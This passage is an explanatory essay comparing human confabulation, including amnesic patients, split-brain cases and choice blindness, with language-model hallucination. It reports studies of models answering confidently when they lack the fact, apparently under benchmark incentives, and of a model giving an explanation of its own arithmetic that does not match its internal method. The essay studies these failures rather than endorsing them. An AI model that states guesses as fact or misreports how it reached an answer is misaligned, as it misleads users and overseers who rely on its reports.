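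This would also explain why confabulations last. Schnider suggests that the brain stores thoughts again as they occur, along with the result of the filtering. A healthy person can therefore remember the next day that he only thought about going to the office. A patient whose filter has failed stores the thought as an event. Some patients do later recall things they had only talked about as if they had lived through them.

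#### From absent rewards to absent patients

Schnider believes the filter grew out of a much older ability that psychologists call extinction, which is learning that an expected event no longer happens. A rat, for example, eventually stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. The retired psychiatrist kept leaving therapy to see her patients even though she never found any waiting.

Animal evidence points to the same part of the brain. Monkeys with damage to area 13, at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, have a specific difficulty with extinction, and the area contains many neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. To test patients, Nahum and colleagues repeatedly showed them two faces and asked which would have a black disk on its nose. The disk normally stayed with the same face. After four to six correct choices it failed to appear, which meant it had moved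 to the other face. Patients who acted on their confabulations stuck with the old face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other amnesic patients. Together with delayed recall of a word list, this error rate correctly classified 93% of the patients.

In an earlier study, the two groups learned equally well which face had the disk, which suggested that only extinction was impaired. In the 2012 study, however, the confabulators were also somewhat worse at this learning, more often switching away from a face that had just been correct. The deficit may therefore be less specific than the theory requires, although the groups differed much more clearly in extinction.

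Dopamine neurons briefly fall silent when an expected reward does not come, so extra dopamine should make this signal harder to detect. Healthy volunteers gave more false "yes" answers on a hard version of the picture task after taking L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

Schnider says the theory covers only part of confabulation. Relatively few of the patients who give false answers to questions have a faulty filter. The picture task also separates patients less well when researchers choose them by the cause of their brain damage and do not match them for severity of amnesia, as in Gilboa's study. Discover reports that the British neuroscientists Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice also think failed filtering is only part of the explanation. Schnider's group found that spotting a drawing that only resembles an earlier one produces a signal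 at the same 200 to 300 milliseconds, but with the opposite polarity. The brain may well run separate early checks on a memory's content and on its relevance to the present, in which case Gilboa and Schnider could each be right about some patients.

### Temporal consciousness and the hippocampus

Dalla Barba rejects the idea that the mind checks its memories. His theory distinguishes two kinds of awareness. Knowing consciousness is awareness of general facts, including facts about oneself, such as having gone to school. Temporal consciousness is awareness of particular events as part of one's own past, present or future. Most amnesic patients keep knowing consciousness, so they can say who was president or what medicine might achieve in ten years.

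According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, complete destruction of the hippocampus on both sides abolishes temporal consciousness. Such a patient has no experience of remembering and does not confabulate. In a confabulating patient, temporal consciousness still works, but the traces of single events are weak or inaccessible. It operates instead on stronger traces, such as habits and well-rehearsed facts, and the patient experiences these as particular events. CA, the 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome, explained that her illness had begun with a sore throat, that she couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. On this account, her hippocampus gave a place in time to whatever reached it, and the false memory did not result from a failure to filter it out.

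Dalla Barba and La Corte make three objections to Schnider's filter. They doubt that anyone could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" in 300 milliseconds. They point out that the picture task spans minutes, whereas patients confabulate about events from long ago. They also argue that monitoring theories in general commit the "homunculus" fallacy of explaining the mind by a little person in the frontal lobe who already knows which memories are true.

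The first objection fails because Schnider's filter does not verify what a memory is about. The homunculus charge is also weak against a mechanism built on extinction, which is learning that an expected outcome no longer occurs. Sea slugs and fruit flies can do this, presumably without an inner agent that judges memories. The charge is stronger against strategic retrieval, where something has to compare a candidate memory with the rest of what the person knows. The objection about time spans is the most serious of the three. A test of whether patients can distinguish two runs an hour apart may measure something that merely accompanies confusion between this year and 1976. Scores improve as individual patients recover, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

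The two sides disagree most sharply about whether confabulation requires a hippocampus. Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that a patient needs at least part of one. They cite a review of 79 cases, none with hippocampal damage, and 28 other confabulators with normal hippocampi. Schnider replies that confabulators often have no hippocampal damage but can have very severe damage, and that it does not protect against confabulation. His group's main example is a young lawyer with limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain's memory regions, who searched desperately for her files because she believed she was due in court. Dalla Barba and La Corte answer that her inflammation was pronounced only on the left and mild on the right.

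They agree about what happened to the lawyer's brain but disagree about whether it counts. Dalla Barba and La Corte list findings that would refute their theory, including a confabulating patient whose hippocampi are both completely destroyed. Such damage is rare, and the one published candidate they discuss, from 1973, has no clear record of the state of the hippocampus. The Toulouse patients do not settle the matter either. Their sense of having just woken up resembles the loss of personal time that the theory predicts, but they could still describe that loss as something happening to them.

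### Where the damage is

Schnider links the confabulations that patients act on to damage in the orbitofrontal cortex and its direct connections, whereas Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than twenty damaged regions among confabulators and conclude that no single site is responsible. Part of this disagreement arises because Schnider's claim covers only patients who act on what they say.

*Network Localization of Spontaneous Confabulation* offers a way to reconcile Schnider's and Dalla Barba's accounts. The researchers collected 25 lesions from published cases and used brain scans of 1,000 people to find which regions normally work together with each damaged spot. The lesions were scattered, but all 25 had connections to the mammillary bodies, the small structures that typically shrink in Korsakoff syndrome. They also had stronger connections to the orbitofrontal cortex than 53 lesions that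 had caused amnesia. The orbitofrontal result fits Schnider's account, and the mammillary result fits Dalla Barba's because the mammillary bodies lie on the main route out of the hippocampus. The finding therefore supports a shared circuit but doesn't show what the circuit does. It also depends on lesion network mapping, and researchers are still examining whether that method can find networks specific to one symptom. Cui, Zhu and colleagues defend a strengthened version of it in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*.

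A lesion in the typical area is not enough to make a patient act on false memories. Four patients in the 2012 study had orbitofrontal lesions, one of them on both sides, and did not do so. Schnider acknowledges that only a minority of people with a typical lesion develop lasting confusion about reality, and that virtually all of that minority eventually recover, sometimes after many months. There is no good explanation yet for why so few develop the confusion or why nearly all of them recover.

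### Wishful memories

Confabulations are often pleasant. Martin Conway, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and their colleagues proposed a motivational explanation, in which patients recall things in a way that preserves a coherent and more bearable picture of themselves. Alkathiri and colleagues reported a similar bias towards pleasant content when confabulating patients falsely recalled or recognized items in memory tests. *Confabulations (II)*, a review of the competing models, notes that motivational explanations have been regaining popularity, but regards strategic retrieval as the framework best able to incorporate the others.

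Dark confabulations, such as the funeral of a wife and daughter, are the obvious counterexample, and Korsakoff recorded some in 1891. Many of the false ideas that patients act on concern dull obligations, such as business meetings. Schnider describes how the psychiatrist and the lawyer resented the reality they insisted on.

His group also tested this idea experimentally. Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, gave 19 healthy people the two-run picture task with pleasant and neutral photographs. If wishes weakened the filter, participants in the second run should have wrongly accepted pleasant pictures from the first run more often than neutral ones. They correctly rejected 96.2% of the pleasant pictures and 96.7% of the neutral ones, and the early electrical signal was equally strong for both.

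This is fairly weak evidence about patients, because the volunteers had intact filters and scored near the ceiling, and a relaxing landscape photograph doesn't show anything people badly want to be true. It does count against the claim that pleasantness helps a memory past Schnider's filter. Wishes could still influence which memories come up, but that would leave open why patients don't notice that a memory is false, since healthy people have wishes too and generally notice when they are daydreaming.

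### What a machine would need in order to fail this way

To fail in the way strategic retrieval describes, a machine would need stored items that a cue can bring back, and a check separate from the process that produces the candidates. The right answer should be among those candidates at least some of the time, even though the check fails to select it. Producing a plausible falsehood would not be enough to count as this kind of failure.

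Schnider's account requires more of the store, which must contain accurate records that have gone out of date. A reasonable counterpart would be an assistant that keeps notes on earlier conversations and starts a task its user cancelled a month ago. The note would be genuine, but nothing would have marked it as no longer current. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays for Kalai look different, since no evidence suggests that any of them was a true record attached to the wrong occasion.

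Dalla Barba's theory would apply only to a machine that has a past of its own and a process that can mistake a routine in that past for a single event, though the machine would not need a check. The motivational account applies only to a machine that finds some versions of its own situation more bearable than others.

The two checking theories also assume that a working check has been damaged. The psychiatrist once had a filter that worked, and patients who recover regain theirs, which is much of the reason for thinking that a filter exists. To make the same case for a language model, an engineer would have to find a check, show that it catches errors, and show that disabling it lets false statements through while leaving the stored information intact. If the model never had a check, its false statements would need a different explanation, even if they sounded like the psychiatrist's.

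## How a language model comes to state a falsehood with confidence

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model continued with "Pickleball". It had no information about a Michael Batkin, but a sentence like that usually ends with a sport. When the researchers asked which sport Batkin plays in a conversation format, the model apologized and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

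The same network produced both replies, and it lacked the same information both times. An explanation of hallucination therefore has to cover where the pickleball came from in the first reply and what suppressed it in the second, much as a theory of confabulation has to explain both the false memory and the failure to reject it.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

A language model can pick up errors from false statements in its training text, but Kalai and colleagues proved that a model pretrained only on true statements will still generate false ones about facts that follow no pattern. Their proof compares generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In this imaginary test, half of the statements are true ones from the training distribution, and half are plausible false ones picked at random.

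Any language model can take the test. It counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements. The theorem then says:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and E is the number that are false. For a birthday, V/E is only 1/364, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their real share of the training distribution. Pretraining keeps δ small because, whenever the total is too high or too low, simply rescaling it would improve the model's predictions.

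The theorem holds because a model can fail the test in only two ways. If it gives a false statement a probability above the cutoff, it will generate that statement at least that often. If it gives true statements too little probability, the rest must go to other plausible statements, nearly all of which are false. A model rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling has patterns it can learn to classify accurately, but it classifies strangers' birthdays badly and gets them wrong, since nothing about a name indicates a birthday.

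For facts of this kind, the error rate depends on how many of them appear exactly once in training. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements about birthdays, including some admissions that the writer does not know, and 20 million of them give the birthday of someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about the same share of further statements, 20%, would give the birthday of someone whose birthday has not appeared before. A model that imitates the text well will state unseen birthdays about that often, but it has no information about the dates, so it will be right about once in 365 attempts. After subtracting about half a percentage point for lucky guesses and 1.5 points for the size of the sample, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 18%, minus δ.

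Einstein's birthday appears many times in any large collection of text, so models rarely get it wrong. The bound also applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. But it would be poor at imitating human writing, which is what models are pretrained to do.

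### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training teaches models to decline such questions to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing a stranger's birthday is then worth 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

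"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining to answer earns zero. A model that is right with probability p can then expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering, which is more than zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

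Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models from the second half of 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a precaution in which the model answers twice, independently, and abstains if its answers conflict. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The rates of wrong answers and abstentions were calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

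| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with comparison | Wrong, with comparison | Abstained, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Comparing answers reduced every model's errors, but it also removed some correct answers. A developer who cares about accuracy scores would have a reason to leave out the comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 also ranks last on accuracy, although it gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 or Grok 4.

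But grading can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on almost none, although their developers face the same leaderboards. When the instructions set the penalty for an error at three or nine times the reward for a correct answer, all four models scored below zero without the comparison step, which is worse than if they had declined every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. The experiment doesn't show whether they overestimated their chances of being right or had a tendency to answer that the instructions couldn't overcome.

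#### Separating ignorance from guessing

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that measures a model's accuracy separately from its tendency to give false answers. Models answer from memory, without a search engine. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so a model can lower its rate by abstaining more often, even if it learns nothing new. The same calculation on the SimpleQA results gives about 97% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini had the most knowledge of the four models, but when it lacked an answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of abstaining.

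The website Live in the Future lists AA-Omniscience hallucination rates for three models from spring 2026: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It lists GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57%, which would mean the model answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and declined to answer only 6%. These figures are second-hand and come from different questions than SimpleQA's, so they are weak evidence about whether models are improving, but they suggest that leading models differ greatly in their tendency to guess.

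### The pathway that holds an answer back

To find out why Claude 3.5 Haiku declined the question about Michael Batkin, the Anthropic researchers divided its internal activity into features, patterns that each respond to a recognizable topic or situation. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others. The conversation format alone activated a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question, so this model declines by default.

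A familiar name such as "Michael Jordan" activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". "Michael Batkin" does not activate them, so the model declines to answer. The researchers confirmed this by intervening in the network. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, its reply sometimes suggested uncertainty.

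The pathway can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, apparently enough to suppress the refusal. When the researchers turned those features down far enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

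This is a case study of one model and a few prompts. The researchers had to push the features much harder than they normally fire, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Still, *Do I Know This Entity?*, a slightly earlier study of other models, reached a similar result. It found internal directions that mark whether a model recognizes a person or a film, and pushing the model's activations along them could make it refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) extended this work to Polish and found that stopping a model from abstaining was as easy as making it abstain.

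#### Models that answer by default

Not every model refuses by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 factual questions. The model answered 30% correctly, declined 19% and got 51% wrong. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended, nearly all of which mentioned a year. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, it was wrong two-thirds of the time and never declined.

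Before the model generated its first word, Kazei could predict from its internal state whether it would refuse or answer wrongly. This prediction was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best one based on the question alone. Of the two, only refusals had a distinct internal pattern. Wrong answers, which Kazei calls confabulations, looked like ordinary attempts to answer in which the fact was missing.

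Pushing the internal state towards refusal made most of the wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third became actual refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Pushing it the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and did not change the correct answers. Kazei concludes that this direction controls how the reply opens and does not affect the knowledge behind it.

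Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable questions and on unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that does not contain the answer. Just before each model's first word, they compared the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention with the score of the most likely token that would not. In 97.6% of cases, the higher score matched what the model then did.

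On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that favour answering tended to come early, and those that favour abstaining came late and were often too weak to reverse the decision. When the researchers moderately strengthened the parts that favour abstaining, unsupported answers fell by a third, but unnecessary abstentions rose by almost as much. Even extreme strengthening did not eliminate the unsupported answers.

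The picture of two opposing forces is probably too simple, though. Removing the parts that favour answering mostly made the models answer more, when it should have made them abstain more. These parts also seem to help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate program to read the activity of both sets of parts and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. The models therefore contained information about whether a question was answerable that their replies did not reflect.

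This result gives some support to Broersen's argument in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (2025) that chatbots do not base what they say on the knowledge we attribute to them. Broersen also argues that more training cannot fix this, because the core training technique for language models does not allow the connection to form. This second claim seems too strong, because Claude 3.5 Haiku does have such a connection, though an unreliable one. Whether the model recognizes a name affects whether it answers, and it declined the Batkin question only in the conversational format that post-training uses.

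### Whether the two failures are formally the same

*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* attributes hallucination to the transformer architecture alone. It argues that a transformer commits each token as soon as it generates it, and that nothing can revise the token, check it against the world, or reject it before it shapes the next one. The paper claims that Korsakoff confabulation has the same formal structure.

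The paper's own comparison undermines this. It gives the root cause of confabulation as damage that prevents the brain from committing new memories to storage, and the root cause of hallucination as an architecture that commits tokens without reviewing them. These are different failures. The paper's general definition of the failure also requires a system to commit its changes, which the patient supposedly cannot do.

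The premise that patients who confabulate can't store new information is also doubtful. Some of the patients in Schnider's 1996 study stored new information normally but still acted on their confabulations. The premise may be true of many people with Korsakoff syndrome, who store new events very poorly. But because patients can confabulate without a storage problem, such a problem can't be what makes confabulation and hallucination the same.

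Running only forward, generating each token without reviewing earlier ones, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a language model to hallucinate. The theorem about birthdays doesn't depend on generating one word at a time, so a model that produced a whole answer at once would make the same errors if it had learned to imitate the same text. The program with the database and the calculator could also print its answers token by token, with no review, and never hallucinate. Claude 3.5 Haiku ran forward both when it generated "Pickleball" and when it declined to answer, so the direction of processing can't explain the difference between the two replies.

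As the paper says, a model can't delete a token it has already generated, but software can feed a finished draft back to the model and let it reject the draft before the user sees it. The answer comparison that Kalai and colleagues tested works this way. GPT-5 judged its own answers without an outside source of facts, and this cut its wrong answers from 44% to 14%. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also avoid errors that a direct answer contains. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" across ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one.

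The paper argues against this view that written reasoning is still forward-only, because the model commits to each step before starting the next. That is true, but a person checking a memory also has one thought after another. A later step can still overrule an earlier one in these systems, which is what matters for review. However, comparing two drafts will not catch a wrong answer that appears in both. The more a model repeats its errors, the weaker agreement between drafts is as evidence of truth. Even with the comparison, the models answered between 9% and 20% of all the SimpleQA questions wrongly.

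### A damaged check and an unbuilt one

Theories that attribute confabulation to failed monitoring assume that patients once had a working check. Experiments on refusal come close to finding such a check in a language model. Kazei's intervention to encourage answering turned refusals into falsehoods but left correct answers intact. Activating the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly made it invent a sport for Michael Batkin.

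These interventions resemble a brain lesion more than ordinary hallucinations do. Claude 3.5 Haiku was undamaged when it credited Karpathy with someone else's paper. Its refusal pathway responds to familiar names, and Karpathy's name is familiar. By contrast, the retired psychiatrist in Schnider's study had presumably known for decades, before her brain damage, whether she had patients to see.

The pathway in Claude also does a different job from the checks that patients are thought to have lost. It responds mainly to the question, and its effect already shows in the first word of the reply. Most amnesic patients can still do something similar, since they say "I don't know" when asked who Princess Lolita is. Their trouble begins once a memory comes to mind and they must decide whether it is the right one, or whether it belongs to the present. In models, the closest counterpart to this check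 is a review of a finished draft. The developer or user usually has to arrange one, although reasoning models now do some reviewing on their own.

The errors are more alike in what triggers them. In the second run of Schnider's picture test, everything looks familiar, and the patients wrongly accept drawings they saw only in the first. Karpathy's name is familiar too, and the model answers as if it had the fact. In both cases, familiarity, which usually accompanies the right answer, is present without it. However, the patients did see the drawings and are wrong only about when, whereas there is no record of Karpathy writing that paper.

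Patients and models may also decline a question because of its type. A patient can decline the question about 13 March 1985 without searching his memory. Qwen3-1.7B seems to decline questions that mention a recent year and to attempt the others, whether or not it has the answer. A reliance on question type would explain why neither reliably declines an ordinary question when the information is missing.

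If a model's check is incomplete because training built only part of it, different training should produce a better one. Kazei's comparison of three small models provides some evidence for this. Llama 3's post-training included a stage that found questions the model answered confidently but wrongly, and taught it to refuse them. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no such stage. On two standard sets of factual questions, the internal state of Llama 3.2 3B predicted whether its answer would be correct better than the wording of the question did, by 21 to 25 percentage points. That margin was nearly six times Qwen's on one set and about twice on the other.

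Model size did not explain the gap, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did little better than the smaller one. But the three families differ in many ways besides this stage of training, and nobody has yet trained the same model with and without it to see whether the signal appears. A better internal signal would not guarantee fewer hallucinations, because the model would still have to use it, and the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied often did not.

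## Split-brain patients, and models that explain their own answers

A model can contain a signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Explanations of behaviour can fail similarly when the real cause of an action is somewhere in the system but the explanation doesn't draw on it. Split-brain patients are the best-known human example. They give false reasons for their own actions, unlike amnesic patients, whose errors are mostly false facts.

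### The chicken and the shovel

*A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes P.S., a right-handed boy who had severe convulsions at about age two and uncontrollable seizures from age ten. In January 1976, surgeons cut his corpus callosum completely.

The researchers could show something to only one of P.S.'s hemispheres because each hemisphere receives visual input from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. P.S. sat about a metre from a screen and looked at a dot in the middle. A projector then showed a word or picture to one side of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for his eyes to turn towards it.

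The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga recounts the most famous of these experiments in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). P.S.'s left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken's claw, and his right hemisphere received a snow scene. Each hemisphere also had four small pictures to choose from. His right hand, whose fingers the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, a sensible match for the claw. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel, a sensible match for the snow.

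The experimenter then asked why he had picked them. According to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, P.S. replied that this was simple, since "The chicken claw goes with the chicken", and added that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He was right about the chicken, but his explanation for the shovel used only the claw and the shovel, which his speaking hemisphere could see, and left out the snow, which it had not seen. He could have said that he didn't know why his left hand had chosen the shovel.

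Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux proposed that the left hemisphere contains an interpreter, a process that looks for reasons and order in whatever happens, including actions that the right hemisphere started. Scientific American describes a guessing game that supports this idea. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order. Someone who always guesses "top" is right 80% of the time. People look for a pattern instead and are right only 68% of the time, the score they would get by guessing "top" on a random 80% of turns (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere settles on "top", as rats do. The left hemisphere looks for a pattern, and patients always have a theory to justify the attempt.

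The interpreter is still more a description than a mechanism, because it doesn't specify how the left hemisphere arrives at one reason rather than another, or why the patient gets no signal that the real cause is missing. The evidence also comes from few patients, and P.S. was unusual even among them because his right hemisphere could spell. When researchers flashed that hemisphere the key words of a question about which job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race" with Scrabble letters, although he usually said aloud that he would be a draftsman. LeDoux and colleagues warn that his case shows what is possible, not what is typical of right hemispheres.

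### How divided a split brain is

The shed is a made-up reason only if the hemisphere that produced it had no access to the snow. Textbook writers assumed this for decades, but some later findings conflict with this assumption. In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues studied two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. These patients couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right, as the classic account predicts. But they could report that something had appeared, wherever it was in the visual field, and identify it well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud.

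de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers who disagree about what such results mean, accept that every patient tested so far can detect and locate things on both sides. They suggest that earlier patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they couldn't identify or name it. Information might cross through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact, or each hemisphere might have some control over both arms. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) favour another explanation, cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up on signals from the other, such as a slight movement of the eyes or face.

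Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested a new group of patients and found the classic pattern in all three whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. A fourth patient, BT, still had about one centimetre of it at the back. They asked the patients to say how many fingers they saw to one side, and to show where the experimenter had touched them, either with the same hand or at the matching place on the other hand.

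| Patient | Corpus callosum | Fingers counted, right side | Fingers counted, left side | Touch located, same hand | Touch located, other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR | cut completely | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | cut completely | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | cut completely | not tested | not tested | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | about 1 cm left | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

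BT behaved as if nothing had been cut. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a companion study by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, used brain scans to show that activity remained widely coordinated between the hemispheres of patients like him. But researchers tested BT about six years after his operation, so his brain may have had time to reorganize around the remaining fibers.

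The operation alone therefore doesn't show that a patient's speaking hemisphere lacks a piece of information, so researchers have to check this for each patient and each kind of task. *Visual integration across fixation* even found that one patient's hemispheres seemed divided when he compared shapes automatically but united when he had to compare them deliberately. The evidence is reasonably good for P.S., who couldn't name the words flashed to his right hemisphere in the Scrabble tests. His answer about the shed also suggests that his speaking hemisphere lacked information about the snow, which would have given him an easier explanation.

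One of the new patients, TJ, seems to have made up an explanation for her own failure. When she tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks using her right hand, she couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly completed five of six patterns. The left hemisphere controls the right hand, so she was explaining a failure of the same hemisphere that spoke, rather than an action of the other one. The cut alone therefore can't account for her false explanation, but she made only two attempts with her right hand, so this evidence is anecdotal.

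### Healthy people who give the wrong reason

In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people with intact brains often do the same. In a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked whether position might have affected it, nearly everyone said no.

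Nisbett and Wilson concede that the shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly, since it is an odd thing to be asked about. Another of their experiments is less open to this objection. They had 81 students memorize pairs of words and later answer questions that the pairs were meant to influence. For example, "ocean–moon" was meant to make students answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the words doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

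A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier goes further, showing people crediting something that didn't help them. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they were stuck, he walked past and set one cord swinging, as if by accident. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Slightly under a third eventually said the swinging cord had helped. Maier also showed some people a decoy, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found useless as a hint. All of them credited the decoy and denied that the swinging cord had helped at all.

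Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice judge what would plausibly cause it, using theories they mostly share with everyone else, rather than looking back at the process that led to it. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may have worked out why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't there. The main evidence is that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment made the same mistakes as its participants. If the participants had been looking inward, they should have known something the outsiders didn't.

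Under this theory, the reasons people give can be right, since a plausible cause is often the real one. Even a wrong answer in the stocking study may not be a confabulation. Bortolotti imagines a shopper to whom the pair on the right looks brightest because of its position. If she says she chose it for its brightness, her explanation is correct and only her belief about the stockings is false. Another shopper might take "Why did you choose it?" as a request to justify the choice, and answer without trying to say what caused it. Bortolotti still finds the original interpretation the most plausible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the experiment tested the wrong thing, because people may be able to observe themselves deciding even though they can't observe what caused the decision. This would defend introspection in general, but P.S. and the shoppers were both asked about causes.

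#### Explaining a choice nobody made

The stocking study shows a pattern across a group, but it can't prove that any particular shopper gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect false reasons in individuals. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

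Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice. Some participants then justified their "choice" with a feature that only the rejected face had. If someone chose a blonde woman and explains that he likes dark hair, he can't be reporting why he chose her.

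Three raters scored the explanations for confidence, detail and emotion without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between those and ordinary explanations. A true explanation and an invented one can sound the same, so this result doesn't show that ordinary explanations are mostly invented too, a possibility Johansson and colleagues raise. A few people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as praising a smile when the woman in the swapped photo wasn't smiling, so some trace of the real choice had survived.

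The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the products before asking them to sample their choice again. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even when bitter grapefruit jam replaced cinnamon-apple, they noticed no more than half the time.

### A model's account of its own arithmetic

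Engineers can look for the cause of a model's answer more directly than psychologists can look for the cause of a shopper's choice. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced the activity inside it. One pathway estimated that the total was somewhere in the nineties. A parallel pathway worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

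When the researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is a correct method, and the one children learn at school, but the researchers had found that the model used a different one.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to add by getting better at predicting the right answer, using whatever internal method worked. It learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the method. The model's false reason therefore comes from a widely shared theory of how such results come about, the same kind of source that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for their shoppers' reasons.

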